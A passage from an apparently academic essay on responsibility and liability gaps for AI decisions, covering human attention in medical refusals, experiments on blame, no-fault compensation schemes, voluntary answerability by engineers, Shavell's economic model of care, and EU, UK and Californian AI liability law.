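The point about saving lives is persuasive when software makes better decisions than people. Susienka accepts this, allowing that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered. But she is also talking about cases in which software and experts would reach the same decision, so using software would save no more lives. A monument would be no use to Ruth. A better substitute would be for a doctor who had not made the decision to sit down with her, explain it and discuss what could still be done. Convention may determine whether a minute's silence is respectful, but whether anyone thought about Ruth before refusing her the drug is a matter of fact.

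Suppose two patients receive identical letters that correctly refuse them a drug and explain why. A doctor spent an hour deciding one case, and software decided the other in a second. Susienka's argument implies that the health service wronged only the patient whose case the software decided. A critic could reply that the doctor's hour was valuable only as a safeguard against mistakes, so it had no value in a case without any.

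The critic's reply is too quick, because some relationships include a duty to pay attention as well as a duty to get things right. If a friend lets a chatbot write his letter of condolence, he has failed you even if he would have written the same words, because you wanted him to think about your loss. It is less clear that Ruth's relationship with a health service includes a duty to pay attention, particularly if she has never met the person who would have decided. Susienka's argument is therefore more convincing when the software replaces Ruth's own doctor than when it replaces an official in another city.

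One of Susienka's supporting arguments is weaker. She objects that AI systems judge people by statistics about others, such as those who live in the same area, and says we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability. But a doctor who says a drug is unlikely to help Ruth is also relying on how it worked in other patients. Ruth can reasonably ask the health service to use the facts that matter, such as her latest scan rather than her postcode, but not to predict her response without comparing her with anyone.

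A human decision doesn't guarantee recognition either. An official who has 72 seconds for each case bears little of the burden of deciding it. A right to a human decision means nothing unless the person deciding has enough time and the power to disagree with the software. Suppose that a health service receives 100 requests a week for a drug and that a doctor needs half an hour to consider each one properly, or 50 hours in all. If the software approved 80 straightforward requests and passed on the 20 that it would have refused, the doctor would need only ten hours. The 80 patients who got the drug would have little to complain about, since the serious decision is the one to withhold it.

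Susienka doubts that human supervision of this kind would be enough, because people are reluctant to overrule software and may become "moral crumple zones", blamed for failures they had little control over. The doctor could reduce this risk by forming her own view before seeing the software's output. Susienka would also let people choose AI judges, for example because human officials had repeatedly treated them unfairly. If patients can waive a human decision, the health service wrongs Ruth by using the software without giving her a choice.

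Susienka also shares Danaher's worry that people who hand over decisions may lose the ability to make them well. She adds that citizens may stop feeling responsible for how their society treats people. Ruth has an interest in this, as everyone does, but it doesn't wrong her in particular.

### What experiments can settle

Lima and colleagues ran two experiments, each with 200 people, who read about bail decisions adapted from 100 real cases in Broward County, Florida. An AI system or a person advised on bail in one experiment and made the decision in the other. Participants then rated statements about eight kinds of responsibility, including whether the decision-maker should take the blame or justify the decision.

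Participants in the study by Lima and colleagues blamed AI systems and people to a similar degree. They gave people more responsibility for carrying out and overseeing the task, but expected both to justify what they did. Lima and colleagues also cite earlier work by Furlough and others, who found that people blamed robots and humans similarly when the robot was autonomous and the main cause of the harm.

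These answers are hard to take literally. Participants also did not clearly distinguish between AI systems and people when they rated whether the decision-maker should compensate those it had harmed, even though a computer program has no money. They may have meant that somebody should pay on the program's behalf, and their answers about blame could be similarly indirect. Participants also did not have to choose between punishing a machine and punishing its maker, so the experiments cannot show which would satisfy a victim.

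In *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, Yochanan Bigman and colleagues report eight studies of hiring decisions that discriminated by gender. People were less outraged when an algorithm discriminated than when a person did, and less inclined to hold the company liable, mainly because they did not think the algorithm was prejudiced. These results are compatible with the bail experiments, since people can blame two decision-makers equally and still be angrier with one of them. The studies also concerned different kinds of decision.

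The participants were right that an algorithm has no prejudiced motives. But an applicant rejected because she is a woman loses the job whether a person or an algorithm rejects her, and a company that never checked its algorithm for discrimination has wronged her. If public reactions determined who was responsible, a company could reduce its responsibility just by using software to make its decisions. This is a good reason to think that public reactions can be mistaken, and that low outrage is poor evidence that no one has wronged the victim.

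High outrage is no better as evidence of a wrong, because people may be angry with an engineer who did everything she should have. Experiments can still help a health service predict which decisions patients will contest and which explanations they will find useful. But most participants in these studies were judging harm to someone else, and a patient in Ruth's position might react quite differently. Even if she were too ill to be angry, the health service would still owe her its reasons.

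## Meeting victims' claims when no one is to blame

The woman with the mirror can receive money, an explanation and perhaps an apology even when no one is to blame for her accident. Money is the easiest to provide, and governments have been paying victims without proof of fault for decades. It is less clear who should explain and apologise when everyone was careful, or how much an explanation or apology would mean to her.

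### Compensation without fault

To win an ordinary negligence claim, the woman would have to prove that the taxi company failed to take reasonable care. The company did take reasonable care, so she would lose. A no-fault scheme pays anyone injured by a certain kind of cause, such as a road accident or a vaccine, whether or not someone was careless. In return, claimants usually give up some of their right to sue.

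New Zealand has the broadest scheme. Since 1974, a public body now called the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC) has covered almost everyone injured by accident in the country, including tourists. A claimant has to show that an accident caused her injury, but not that anyone was at fault. Employers, workers and vehicle owners pay levies, and the government pays for people who are not earning. In the year to March 2026, the workers' levy was 1.67 per cent of earnings, up to a ceiling. ACC receives about two million claims a year.

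A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi in Auckland would therefore already be covered, though she would get less than a court might award. Suppose she earns $1,500 a week and misses ten weeks of work. ACC pays 80 per cent of lost earnings after the first week, so she would receive 9 × $1,200 = $10,800 of the $15,000 she lost. ACC would also cover the cost of her treatment, but it would pay a lump sum only if the injury left her with a serious permanent impairment. She could not sue for compensation even if the company had been careless, although a court could award exemplary damages to punish outrageous conduct.

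ACC covers injuries caused by medical treatment, but the law excludes those due solely to a decision about allocating resources. So if Ruth became more ill because her health service's software refused her an expensive cancer drug, ACC would probably pay her nothing.

The American vaccine injury programme is a closer model for a single industry. Congress created it in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market. A tax on each dose pays for it, at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents. The claimant brings her case against the government in a federal court, usually within three years of her first symptoms. If her injury appears in an official table and began within the time listed there, the court presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves otherwise. If not, she must prove that the vaccine caused it. Compensation for pain and suffering cannot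 exceed $250,000, the limit set in 1986. She must use the programme before she can sue the manufacturer, and a 2011 Supreme Court ruling bars her from suing over a vaccine's design.

By 2025, the programme had paid more than $5 billion on about 12,000 claims, and the court had dismissed roughly as many. According to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which runs the programme, about 60 per cent of awards came from settlements in which the government had not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury. A family can therefore receive money without anyone acknowledging that the vaccine harmed their child.

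A fund for driverless taxis need not be expensive. Waymo's figures imply about 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. If each crash cost the fund a hypothetical $100,000, a levy of about seven cents a mile would cover them all, whoever was at fault. Medical software would be harder to insure this way. A recording can show that a taxi hit someone, but the family of a patient who died after software changed her treatment may be unable to prove that she would otherwise have lived. They might need the cause to be presumed in specified cases, as it is under the vaccine table.

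Ending lawsuits may make companies less careful, but it also gives them less reason to hide what went wrong. But victims lose the chance to have a court order the company to hand over its records. New Zealand has a separate commissioner who investigates patients' complaints. A fund for driverless taxis would need an investigator with similar powers, or victims would be paid without learning anything about their accidents.

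### Britain's driverless cars

Britain has a different arrangement, in which the victim keeps her right to sue but does not have to use it. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer must pay the injured person without proof of fault. Her own carelessness can reduce the payment. The insurer can then try to recover the money from anyone who is legally responsible, such as the manufacturer under product liability law. The insurer would have to pay the woman with the mirror even if it could recover nothing.

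The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 also protects the person in the driving seat, called the *user-in-charge*. She must be fit to drive and ready to take over when the car gives her adequate warning, but prosecutors generally cannot charge her with an offence arising from how the car drives itself. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that the main responsibility passes to the "authorised self-driving entity", such as the manufacturer. This company must ensure that the car continues to drive safely and legally, and the regulator can fine it or suspend its authorisation. A taxi with no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator. The Department for Transport's *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence* lists the operator's duties, which include keeping the vehicle roadworthy and responding to breakdowns and other incidents.

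Parliament has thus deliberately created a culpability gap for the user and given the duties to a company. This is usually fair, because someone whom the law allows to stop watching the road is not to blame for failing to watch it. But the immunity would normally also cover a user who happens to look up, sees the woman three seconds before the collision and decides not to brake, even though he is to blame. Parliament could have made such a user liable for failing to intervene, but users would then have to keep watching in case they later had to justify doing nothing. Rafaela Vasquez had that job in Tempe, and people do it poorly. It seems better to let a few bad users escape prosecution than to make every user supervise the car.

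The company's duties depend on how safely its cars have to drive. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, the Department for Transport proposed that the cars be as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. When an earlier government proposed this standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it. Some respondents wanted a higher one. The department replies that no one has defined a higher standard that regulators could measure, and that adopting one could delay the cars and their benefits. It also considers zero collisions an unrealistic expectation. Inspectors will be able to investigate collisions to find out what happened, but not to establish who was to blame, so a victim may receive an explanation even when no one is at fault.

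Most of this is not yet in operation. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026) noted in June that the government had not listed any vehicle as automated under the 2018 Act, so the insurers' special duty could not yet apply to any car.

Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, reports that companies have been able to seek separate permits for driverless passenger services since 15 May 2026, but that none had completed the first stage in London by early September. Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers there on 3 September under ordinary minicab licences. Each car has a licensed driver who remains legally responsible throughout the journey, even while the software is driving. According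 to Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, published after California's freeway ban in November, Waymo is not expected to start its London service until 2027. For now, London's robotaxi drivers are exposed to the kind of blame that the 2024 Act would spare a user-in-charge.

### Accepting blame in advance

An insurer that had nothing to do with the accident can pay the woman's bills, but it cannot meaningfully apologise for what happened. In *Moral entanglement*, Goetze (2021) distinguishes three ways of taking responsibility for what another agent or process has done: accepting fault for it, assuming obligations because of it, and fulfilling those obligations.

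The most ambitious proposal is for someone to accept the blame in advance. In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens (2013) agree with Sparrow that neither the programmer nor the machine can fairly be blamed for what a fully autonomous weapon does. But they think a senior commander or politician could give what they call a "blank check". She would agree to take the blame, and any punishment, for whatever the weapons did, even if nothing except this agreement connected her with their actions. They compare her to a ship's captain, whose job includes accepting blame for what her officers do. If no one is willing to make this agreement, they think the army should not deploy the weapons.

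The proposal would give commanders a strong reason to insist on thorough testing, but it may not make them blameworthy. Kiener (2022) presents a dilemma in *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* If the commander was at fault, she is already to blame and her signature adds nothing, but if she was not at fault, it would be wrong to blame her, whatever she signed. Similarly, announcing that you deserve to be hated does not make you a fitting object of hatred.

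Champagne and Tonkens could replace moral blame with strict liability in criminal law. Kiener replies that strict liability is normally for minor offences that carry little stigma, whereas war crimes are serious and stigmatized. The commander's consent might make strict liability fairer, but when she accepts the post she cannot foresee what the weapons will do. Letting her decide case by case would give her a real choice, but if she refused, the responsibility gap would remain.

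Champagne and Tonkens concede that victims may not be satisfied with the punishment, but think some fair retribution is better than none. But a commander who took every precaution is a poor target for retribution. She did not treat the victims' lives as worthless, so punishing her would not satisfy families who want the person who did.

### Agreeing to answer

Kiener's own proposal does not involve blame. He assumed for the sake of argument that AI leaves responsibility gaps, though two years later he argued that it produces an abundance of answerable people. He thinks people can choose to close gaps in answerability. Someone who helped develop or use a system can make herself answerable for harm it has caused by saying that she takes responsibility for it, much as she can create an obligation by making a promise. She then owes the victim an explanation, and perhaps an apology and steps to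 prevent another accident.

He bases this on David Owens's theory of promises. Owens thinks people benefit from having some control over what others owe them. If you promise to help me move house, I can hold you to it or release you. Kiener says an injured person has a similar interest in being owed an explanation, which is different from simply being given one. An engineer at the taxi company who speaks to the woman as a favour can end the conversation when the questions become awkward. But if the engineer has made herself answerable, the woman can insist on an answer or decide she has heard enough.

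Kiener limits this power to take responsibility to people involved in developing or using the system, because a stranger who apologised for the woman's broken leg would be meddling and might distract attention from the people she wanted to hear from. He thinks the power is most valuable when the person who uses it was close to the accident or made an important contribution to the system.

### The lorry driver and the engineer

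Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own shows why someone might want to answer for a harm without being to blame. Williams called the driver's feeling *agent-regret*. A bystander can regret that the child died, but the driver regrets that he killed the child, and he may want to do something for the family. Other people will tell him it was not his fault, but they would think less of him if he agreed at once and thought no more about it.

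When a driverless taxi injures someone, there is no driver, and its engineers were elsewhere and each worked on only part of the system. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, argues that the engineers are still *morally entangled* with what the taxi does, because it is unclear where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. They chose the training data, set the goals and decided when the system had learned enough. Goetze compares them to parents whose child angrily pours hot gravy over a cousin at dinner. People expect the parents to apologise and help clean up. In Goetze's view, engineers should similarly apologise, explain what happened, help to make amends and change the system, even when they are not to blame.

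According to Goetze, a person has stronger reasons to take responsibility for a harm if the role that connects her with it is more important to her identity. This is plausible for parents but odd for engineers, because an engineer who loves her work would owe the victim more than a colleague who does the same job only for the salary. Goetze also says that engineers are well placed to foresee harm and correct the system. This is a better reason because it applies to both engineers equally, but it makes answering for accidents part of the job, whatever the job means to them.

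### Whether this is what the victim wanted

If the woman wants to know what the company will change, an engineer who volunteers to take responsibility can tell her. The engineer may still be unable to explain the accident, because the network is opaque, but can promise to investigate and report the findings honestly.

An apology raises a deeper problem. Kiener holds that a genuine apology requires responsibility, since without it the words express only regret, and he thinks an engineer can meet this condition by taking responsibility. But according to one of the works he quotes, to apologise for an action is to admit that one *was* responsible for it. What the engineer says after the accident cannot change whether she was responsible when it happened, any more than it can make her blameworthy. She can truthfully say that she is sorry for her part in building the car and that she now accepts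 a duty to the woman. This may mean a great deal to a victim who wants the company to recognise what happened to her, but it will disappoint one who wants an admission that the company wronged her, which an honest engineer cannot make if the company was careful.

The parents in Goetze's example show that an apology can be valuable without an admission of fault. But their apology is valuable partly because they make it without being told to. If the company's lawyers write the engineer's apology and her manager tells her to deliver it, the woman may reasonably think that no one has taken responsibility.

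### When no one volunteers

Engineers may stay silent because they fear that an apology will help someone sue them. The law can reduce this fear. Under the Compensation Act 2006, an apology in England and Wales is not in itself an admission of negligence. Engineers also have less reason to fear a lawsuit if an insurer has already paid the victim.

Some people will still prefer not to come forward. Kiener thinks that taking responsibility can be obligatory, at least when the harm is severe and no one else could do it in a meaningful way. But with AI systems, someone else usually could. If ten engineers could each give the woman a meaningful answer, this obligation may not apply to any of them. Each can wait for another to speak, and she may hear from no one.

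The remedy is to decide before anything goes wrong who will answer for it. Kiener would make accepting answerability a condition of certain jobs. He thinks this avoids his objections to the blank check, because having to explain an accident is much less burdensome than being blamed or punished for it. A regulator could likewise refuse a licence to any taxi company that had not named an officer to answer to the people its cars injured. *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* supports rules of this kind, arguing that organisations' accountability procedures can bring moral benefits that ordinary praise and blame cannot.

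The officer's duty would be less voluntary than the engineer's offer, and her apology might seem more like a formality. But the woman would know whom to ask, and the officer could not refuse to see her. The officer would need access to the company's records and enough authority to get the cars changed. Otherwise she could only offer sympathy and repeat what her employer had told her. The duty would also have to pass to her successor if she left, since a victim's questions may take years to answer.

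## How a gap changes what a developer spends on safety

Critics of responsibility gaps also worry that a company that does not have to pay for the accidents its machines cause has less reason to spend money on preventing them. Having to face the people its cars injure may embarrass a taxi company, but it costs the company little. In *Liability for Accidents* (2005), Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, sets out the standard economic model of this incentive problem.

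### The accident model

A developer spends an amount *x* on care, which might mean more tests, better sensors or slower driving. More care makes an accident less likely, though each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. If *p*(*x*) is the chance of an accident and *L* is the loss it would cause, the total expected cost to society is *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*, and the best level of care is the one that makes this total as small as possible. But the developer looks only at its own costs. If it would have to pay a share *s* of the loss, it chooses *x* to minimise

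*x* + *s* · *p*(*x*) · *L*

Suppose an accident would cause $100 million in losses, and that *p* = 1/(1 + *x*), with *x* in millions of dollars. If the developer spends nothing, an accident is certain. Spending $1 million halves the chance, and spending $9 million cuts it to one in ten. The developer keeps spending until another dollar of care reduces its expected liability by only a dollar. This happens when 100*s*/(1 + *x*)² = 1, so *x* = 10√*s* − 1.

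| Share of the loss the developer pays | Care ($m) | Chance of an accident | Developer's expected cost ($m) | Total expected cost ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9 | 10% | 19 | 19 |
| 50% | 6.1 | 14% | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| 25% | 4 | 20% | 9 | 24 |
| 1% | 0 | 100% | 1 | 100 |

If the developer is liable for only half the loss, the total rises by just $1.2 million, because the last few million dollars spent on care added very little safety. If it is liable for only 1 per cent, the total is more than five times as high. The developer saves $18 million, while everyone else loses $99 million. The exact figures depend on the invented formula for *p*, but they suggest that a small gap in liability may do little damage while a nearly complete one can be disastrous.

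### Strict liability and negligence

Under strict liability the developer pays for all the harm it causes, so *s* is 1 and it spends $9 million. Under negligence it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court requires $9 million of care, the developer will spend exactly that, because it then owes nothing after an accident, whereas spending slightly less would bring its expected costs close to $19 million.

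Both rules therefore lead to the same level of care, although negligence leaves the victims with an expected loss of $10 million. Under negligence, the taxi company would owe the woman with the mirror nothing only if it had been careful, so it still has a reason to take care.

Negligence works less well at limiting how much risky business a company does. Suppose a taxi service would earn $12 million before safety costs. Under negligence, the company makes a $3 million profit by running it. But the service costs society $19 million in care and accidents, so society loses $7 million if the service's earnings reflect its value. Under strict liability, the company would not run it. Shavell adds that courts can enforce only care they can observe. A judge can find out whether engineers ran a required test, but may never learn whether they took an odd result seriously. Strict liability gives the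 company a reason to do both, because it has to pay for every accident.

Negligence has an advantage over strict liability when several companies contribute to an accident. Suppose a carmaker and its software supplier could each have prevented a $100 million loss, and strict liability makes each pay half. Each then takes only as much care as a $50 million loss would justify. Under negligence, if only one of them is careless, it pays the whole $100 million, so both have a strong reason to be careful.

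A rule can also fail to cover a party. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that anyone who could reduce a risk but would not have to pay for the harm will invest too little in prevention. In its example, which is the financial counterpart of Elish's moral crumple zone, a human supervisor who approves an AI system's last step is exposed to liability, while the designer of the component that caused the error is not.

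### Why a developer might not pay

Courts often excuse a company when an accident happens in a freak way. Shavell's example is a dog that drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and then explodes, injuring people nearby. Excusing the mine seems harmless because nobody takes precautions against exploding dogs, but courts may struggle to tell which accidents a company could have foreseen. Almost any accident looks very unlikely if someone describes it in enough detail. For example, a driverless taxi is very unlikely to hit a woman carrying a large mirror on a wet evening, even though one will quite likely hit a pedestrian eventually.

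Courts can ask whether the general kind of risk was foreseeable, rather than the particular error. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) cites a 1949 American case in which a foreseeable risk led to harm in a very unforeseeable way, and the defendant was still liable. If courts treat AI accidents similarly, a developer cannot escape liability merely because nobody could have predicted the particular error.

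Sometimes a victim cannot prove what caused the harm, because courts usually require her to show that the defendant more probably than not caused it. Suppose a hospital's software raises the number of patients who die of a complication each year from 70 to 100. The chance that the software caused any given death is 30 per cent, so no family can win and the developer pays for none of the 30 additional deaths. If the number had risen from 40 to 100, the chance would be 60 per cent, and the developer would have to pay for all 100 deaths, including 40 it did not cause. Some courts have used *proportional liability* to avoid both results. In the first case, the developer would pay each family 30 per cent of its loss, which adds up to the full cost of 30 deaths.

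People also have little reason to sue over losses smaller than the cost of a lawsuit. A benefits system could wrongly refuse thousands of people a few hundred dollars each, and its developer might never face a claim.

A company may also be too poor to pay, which lawyers call being *judgment-proof*. If it has assets of $25 million and causes a loss of $100 million, it can pay only a quarter, so under strict liability it spends $4 million on care instead of $9 million. Negligence can do better here. A company with $36 million would spend $5 million under strict liability and face expected costs of $11 million in all. Under negligence, it can avoid any liability by spending $9 million, so it takes full care. Below $25 million, this advantage disappears. A company with $16 million does better by spending $3 million and risking bankruptcy, since its expected costs are then only $7 million. (These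 figures ignore the fact that spending on care also uses up a company's assets.)

An AI system held liable on its own, with no company behind it, would be the extreme case of a defendant too poor to pay, because it owns nothing. Shavell says making someone who controls a poor defendant pay for the harm can restore the incentive to take care, as when a large contractor has to pay for its subcontractor's accidents.

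*s* falls in each of these cases, but the remedies differ. If victims identify a polluter only one time in four, a court can restore its incentives by making it pay four times the harm when they do. The same order would not restore the incentives of a company that cannot pay even a quarter of the harm.

### Whether it pays not to test

A rule that excuses unforeseeable harm can give a developer a reason not to look for it. Suppose a new driving system has a one-in-five chance of containing a fault that will cause a $100 million loss. A test certain to find the fault costs $2 million, and repairing it costs another $5 million. The expected cost with testing is $3 million (2 + 0.2 × 5), compared with an expected loss of $20 million (0.2 × 100) without it.

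Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the fault, so it runs the test. If it is liable only for faults it knew about, it saves $3 million by not testing. It therefore skips the test, which leaves society $17 million worse off.

Negligence law usually limits how far a developer can benefit from not knowing about a risk. *Operational Agency* (2026) quotes a rule from American product law that a seller "is charged with knowledge of what reasonable testing would reveal", and argues that a developer cannot plead ignorance of a risk that its own system's logs identified. The argument about logs is fair, but on its own such a rule would give developers a reason to keep fewer logs, so a legislature that adopted it should also require adequate records.

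A court can judge a developer by what reasonable testing would have revealed when it can tell which tests were reasonable. Failing to test a car at night is plainly careless, but nobody had thought of testing one with a mirror before the accident. Strict liability gives the taxi company a reason to search for faults that no court or regulator has imagined, because it must pay if they hurt someone.

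*Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014) summarises earlier mathematical work, which found that strict liability gives a company the right incentive to learn about the risks it creates, and that under negligence the incentive depends on the details of the rule and can be too strong. However, Bajtelsmit and Thistle themselves find that insurance can weaken the incentive under either rule. A company that learns its product is dangerous has to pay for more care and perhaps a higher premium, while one that remains ignorant can buy insurance at a price based on the average risk.

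Even under strict liability, a company can gain by hiding or failing to record how an accident happened, because the victim still has to show that the machine caused her injury.

### Liability without blame

In the accident model, a developer's spending on safety depends on the share of the loss it must pay, not on whether anyone is to blame. A legislature can set that share at 100 per cent even when nobody is at fault. If the taxi company is strictly liable for the woman's broken leg, there is still a culpability gap, but the company has a strong financial reason to prevent the next accident. A society can therefore accept a culpability gap without accepting a liability gap.

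The reverse can also happen. If a statute shields a company whose manager knew about the mirrors and kept quiet, the share *s* is zero, so the company saves nothing by preventing the injury.

A no-fault fund can close the compensation gap completely, but if every taxi company pays the same levy per mile regardless of its safety record, none of them saves money by having fewer accidents. A levy that rose with a company's crash rate would restore part of the incentive to prevent them.

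It can be fair to charge a careful company for an accident that was nobody's fault, because the company chose to run the risk and earns money from it. The payment need not express condemnation. The company can include the expected cost of accidents in its fares, so that its passengers pay for the danger their journeys create for pedestrians, who would otherwise bear that cost. This argument justifies compensation, but it would not justify sending a careful engineer to prison.

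### What blame, reputation and regulation add

In a true culpability gap, everyone took reasonable care, so there was no carelessness for blame to deter. The absence of blame weakens incentives only if careless people expect to escape blame too. A manager who thinks investigators will attribute any accident to the machine's autonomy, for example, has less to fear from cutting corners. Society therefore needs to preserve a credible threat of blame for careless people, which requires proper investigations.

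That threat can deter people whom financial liability does not. A manager may gamble on an unsafe launch because he will collect a bonus if it succeeds and shareholders will pay if it fails. Shavell lists criminal liability among the remedies for defendants who have too few assets for financial liability to deter them, because they may still fear prison. Companies can also penalise managers without blaming them, under internal rules of the kind that *Responsibility and Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* supports. A taxi company could, for example, reduce its managers' bonuses whenever injuries rose above a set level, even if no manager was at fault.

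Reputation protects customers better than it protects strangers. In Shavell's model, if passengers can see how safe each company's cars are, they will pay more for safer ones, and companies will take the right amount of care even without liability. But if passengers know only the industry's average, a company that spends more on safety cannot charge more for it, so no company does. Pedestrians, such as the woman with the mirror, have even less influence because they are not customers who can switch to a safer company.

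Competition has mixed effects when one company supplies AI to others. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studies competing firms that use one provider's language model, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. The firms bear the cost of such mistakes, and competition generally leads them to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because the fees it can negotiate don't reflect the full value of making its model safer. In Tsoy's analysis, which covers routine errors but not catastrophes, a legal minimum level of safety increases spending.

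Regulation can also work where lawsuits fail. If a company is too poor to pay damages, an inspector can still check its cars before they hurt anyone, and a regulator can compare death rates across hospitals when no single family could prove what killed a patient. But regulators may know less than the developer about which precautions work. Another advantage of liability is that courts have to act only after someone suffers harm, although each case is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that administrative costs come to a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive. A sensible system would therefore use regulation for known dangers that liability deters poorly, and keep strict liability for dangers that regulators have not thought of.

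### The law in Europe and California

The European Union is about to make liability for AI stricter. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer that was not careless still has to pay for injuries caused by a defect. The victim must prove the defect, her injury and that one caused the other, but a court can order the company to disclose evidence and can presume the product was defective if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the victim has shown that her claim is probably right.

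Manufacturers still have a defence, unless a member state has excluded it. They do not have to pay if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made it impossible to discover the defect while the product was under their control. The defence depends on what could have been discovered, whatever the company actually knew, so a developer cannot qualify simply by refusing to test. The taxi company would probably lose with this defence, because anyone could have discovered the fault by carrying a mirror in front of a car. But the defence may protect a developer whose system failed in a way that no existing method could have detected, and it gives developers less reason to invent better methods.

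The directive does not cover purely financial losses, so it would not help someone wrongly denied benefits by an automated system. A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have made some of these claims easier. It covered harm caused by somebody's fault. Courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presumed that the fault had caused the system's output. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and national law continues to govern such claims. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), which cites the withdrawal, proposes that developers of the most advanced AI systems have new duties to document their safety work, and would link these duties to legal liability.

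California has dealt more directly with the argument that nobody is responsible for what a machine does. Under Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law does not make defendants strictly liable, and they may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or point to somebody else's fault. The taxi company could therefore not defend itself by saying that the car made its own decision, but in a negligence case it could still argue that no one could have foreseen the problem with mirrors.

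A more recent Californian law began as an attempt to reduce liability. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version of Senate Bill 813 that gave civil immunity for harm caused by an AI model if a private organisation designated by the Attorney General had certified the model. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield". In the accident model, such immunity would reduce *s* to zero for certified systems. Developers would take whatever care the certifiers demanded, but would have no financial reason to look for dangers the certifiers had missed.

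The governor signed a very different version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set up a process for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks. Developers do not have to use these organisations, which may charge for assessments but cannot make the fee depend on the result. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, the fact that the system was audited in this way is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". A careful developer can therefore use an audit as evidence, but the audit does not give it immunity.

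### Harm too large for any company to pay

Even a perfect rule of strict liability cannot make a developer pay in full for an accident that bankrupts it or leaves no courts to hear the case. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such catastrophes. His 2024 summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, proposes strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance and a new kind of punitive damages. Strict liability already applies to some unusually dangerous activities. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger, whose owner must pay if it bites someone, even if the owner was careful.

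Courts cannot collect damages after the worst catastrophes, so Weil would have developers pay for the risk earlier, when a smaller, related accident happens. Suppose an AI system has a 1 per cent chance of causing an accident that costs $100 million, and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe that costs $100 trillion. The expected loss is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, but ordinary liability makes the developer consider only the accident. To make the developer consider both, a court would have to add punitive damages of $10 billion ($100 million ÷ 0.01) whenever the smaller accident occurred.

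Under Weil's proposal, a developer could owe punitive damages without having behaved badly, because they are meant to make it pay for risks it imposed on other people. In the Benavides case, by contrast, Tesla's supporters say the company should not pay punitive damages because it did nothing reprehensible. Weil acknowledges that American law now requires malice or recklessness and that no precedent exists for charging a defendant for harm that never happened, so he thinks legislation is the more likely route.

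The proposal also depends heavily on uncertain estimates of probability. If the chance of catastrophe were one in ten million, the right amount of damages would be $1 billion instead of $10 billion, and no court could choose between these estimates with much confidence. If the smaller accident had only a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, the damages would have to be $1 trillion, which hardly any company could pay. Weil concedes that his approach would not work well if developers expect few small accidents before a catastrophe. They might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. He would therefore allow punitive damages only when the precautions that would have prevented the small accident would also have reduced the larger risk, but a court may find this difficult to establish.

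Compulsory insurance does not depend on a warning accident, because the developer would have to persuade an insurer to cover a powerful system before training or releasing it. Shavell's analysis suggests that this requirement helps if the insurer can see what precautions the developer takes and charges less for better ones. If the insurer can't see them, insurance makes the developer less careful.

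*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurers could reduce catastrophic risk from the most advanced AI, because developers are racing for market share and may be overconfident. Trout favours mandatory insurance that covers only catastrophes and encourages the industry to form one specialised insurer, preferably owned by the developers it insures. He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research. Under his proposal, an expert insurer could demand precautions, but no insurer could pay for a catastrophe that killed most of its customers.

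A tax on risk would avoid some of these problems. In Shavell's example, a firm with assets of $100,000 has a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 million of pollution damage. It could not pay for the damage, but it could pay a tax of $10,000, the expected harm. To tax AI developers this way, the state would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, as a court would to calculate Weil's damages, but it could collect the money without waiting for an accident. Lowering the tax for developers who take effective precautions would also encourage care.

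Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until governments regulate the most advanced systems. Weil (2024) replies to them in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. Weil's case is strong for harms after which the company can still pay and the victim can still sue. Van der Merwe and his colleagues have the better argument for catastrophes that might come without warning, since only measures that take effect beforehand can help.

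### When liability delays a safer product

The main objection to heavy liability is that it can keep safer machines off the road. A self-driving taxi company may have to pay for the people its cars kill, but it isn't paid for preventing deaths that human drivers would have caused. Tsoy's model suggests that strict safety regulation poses a similar danger, because it reduces profits and might slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market.

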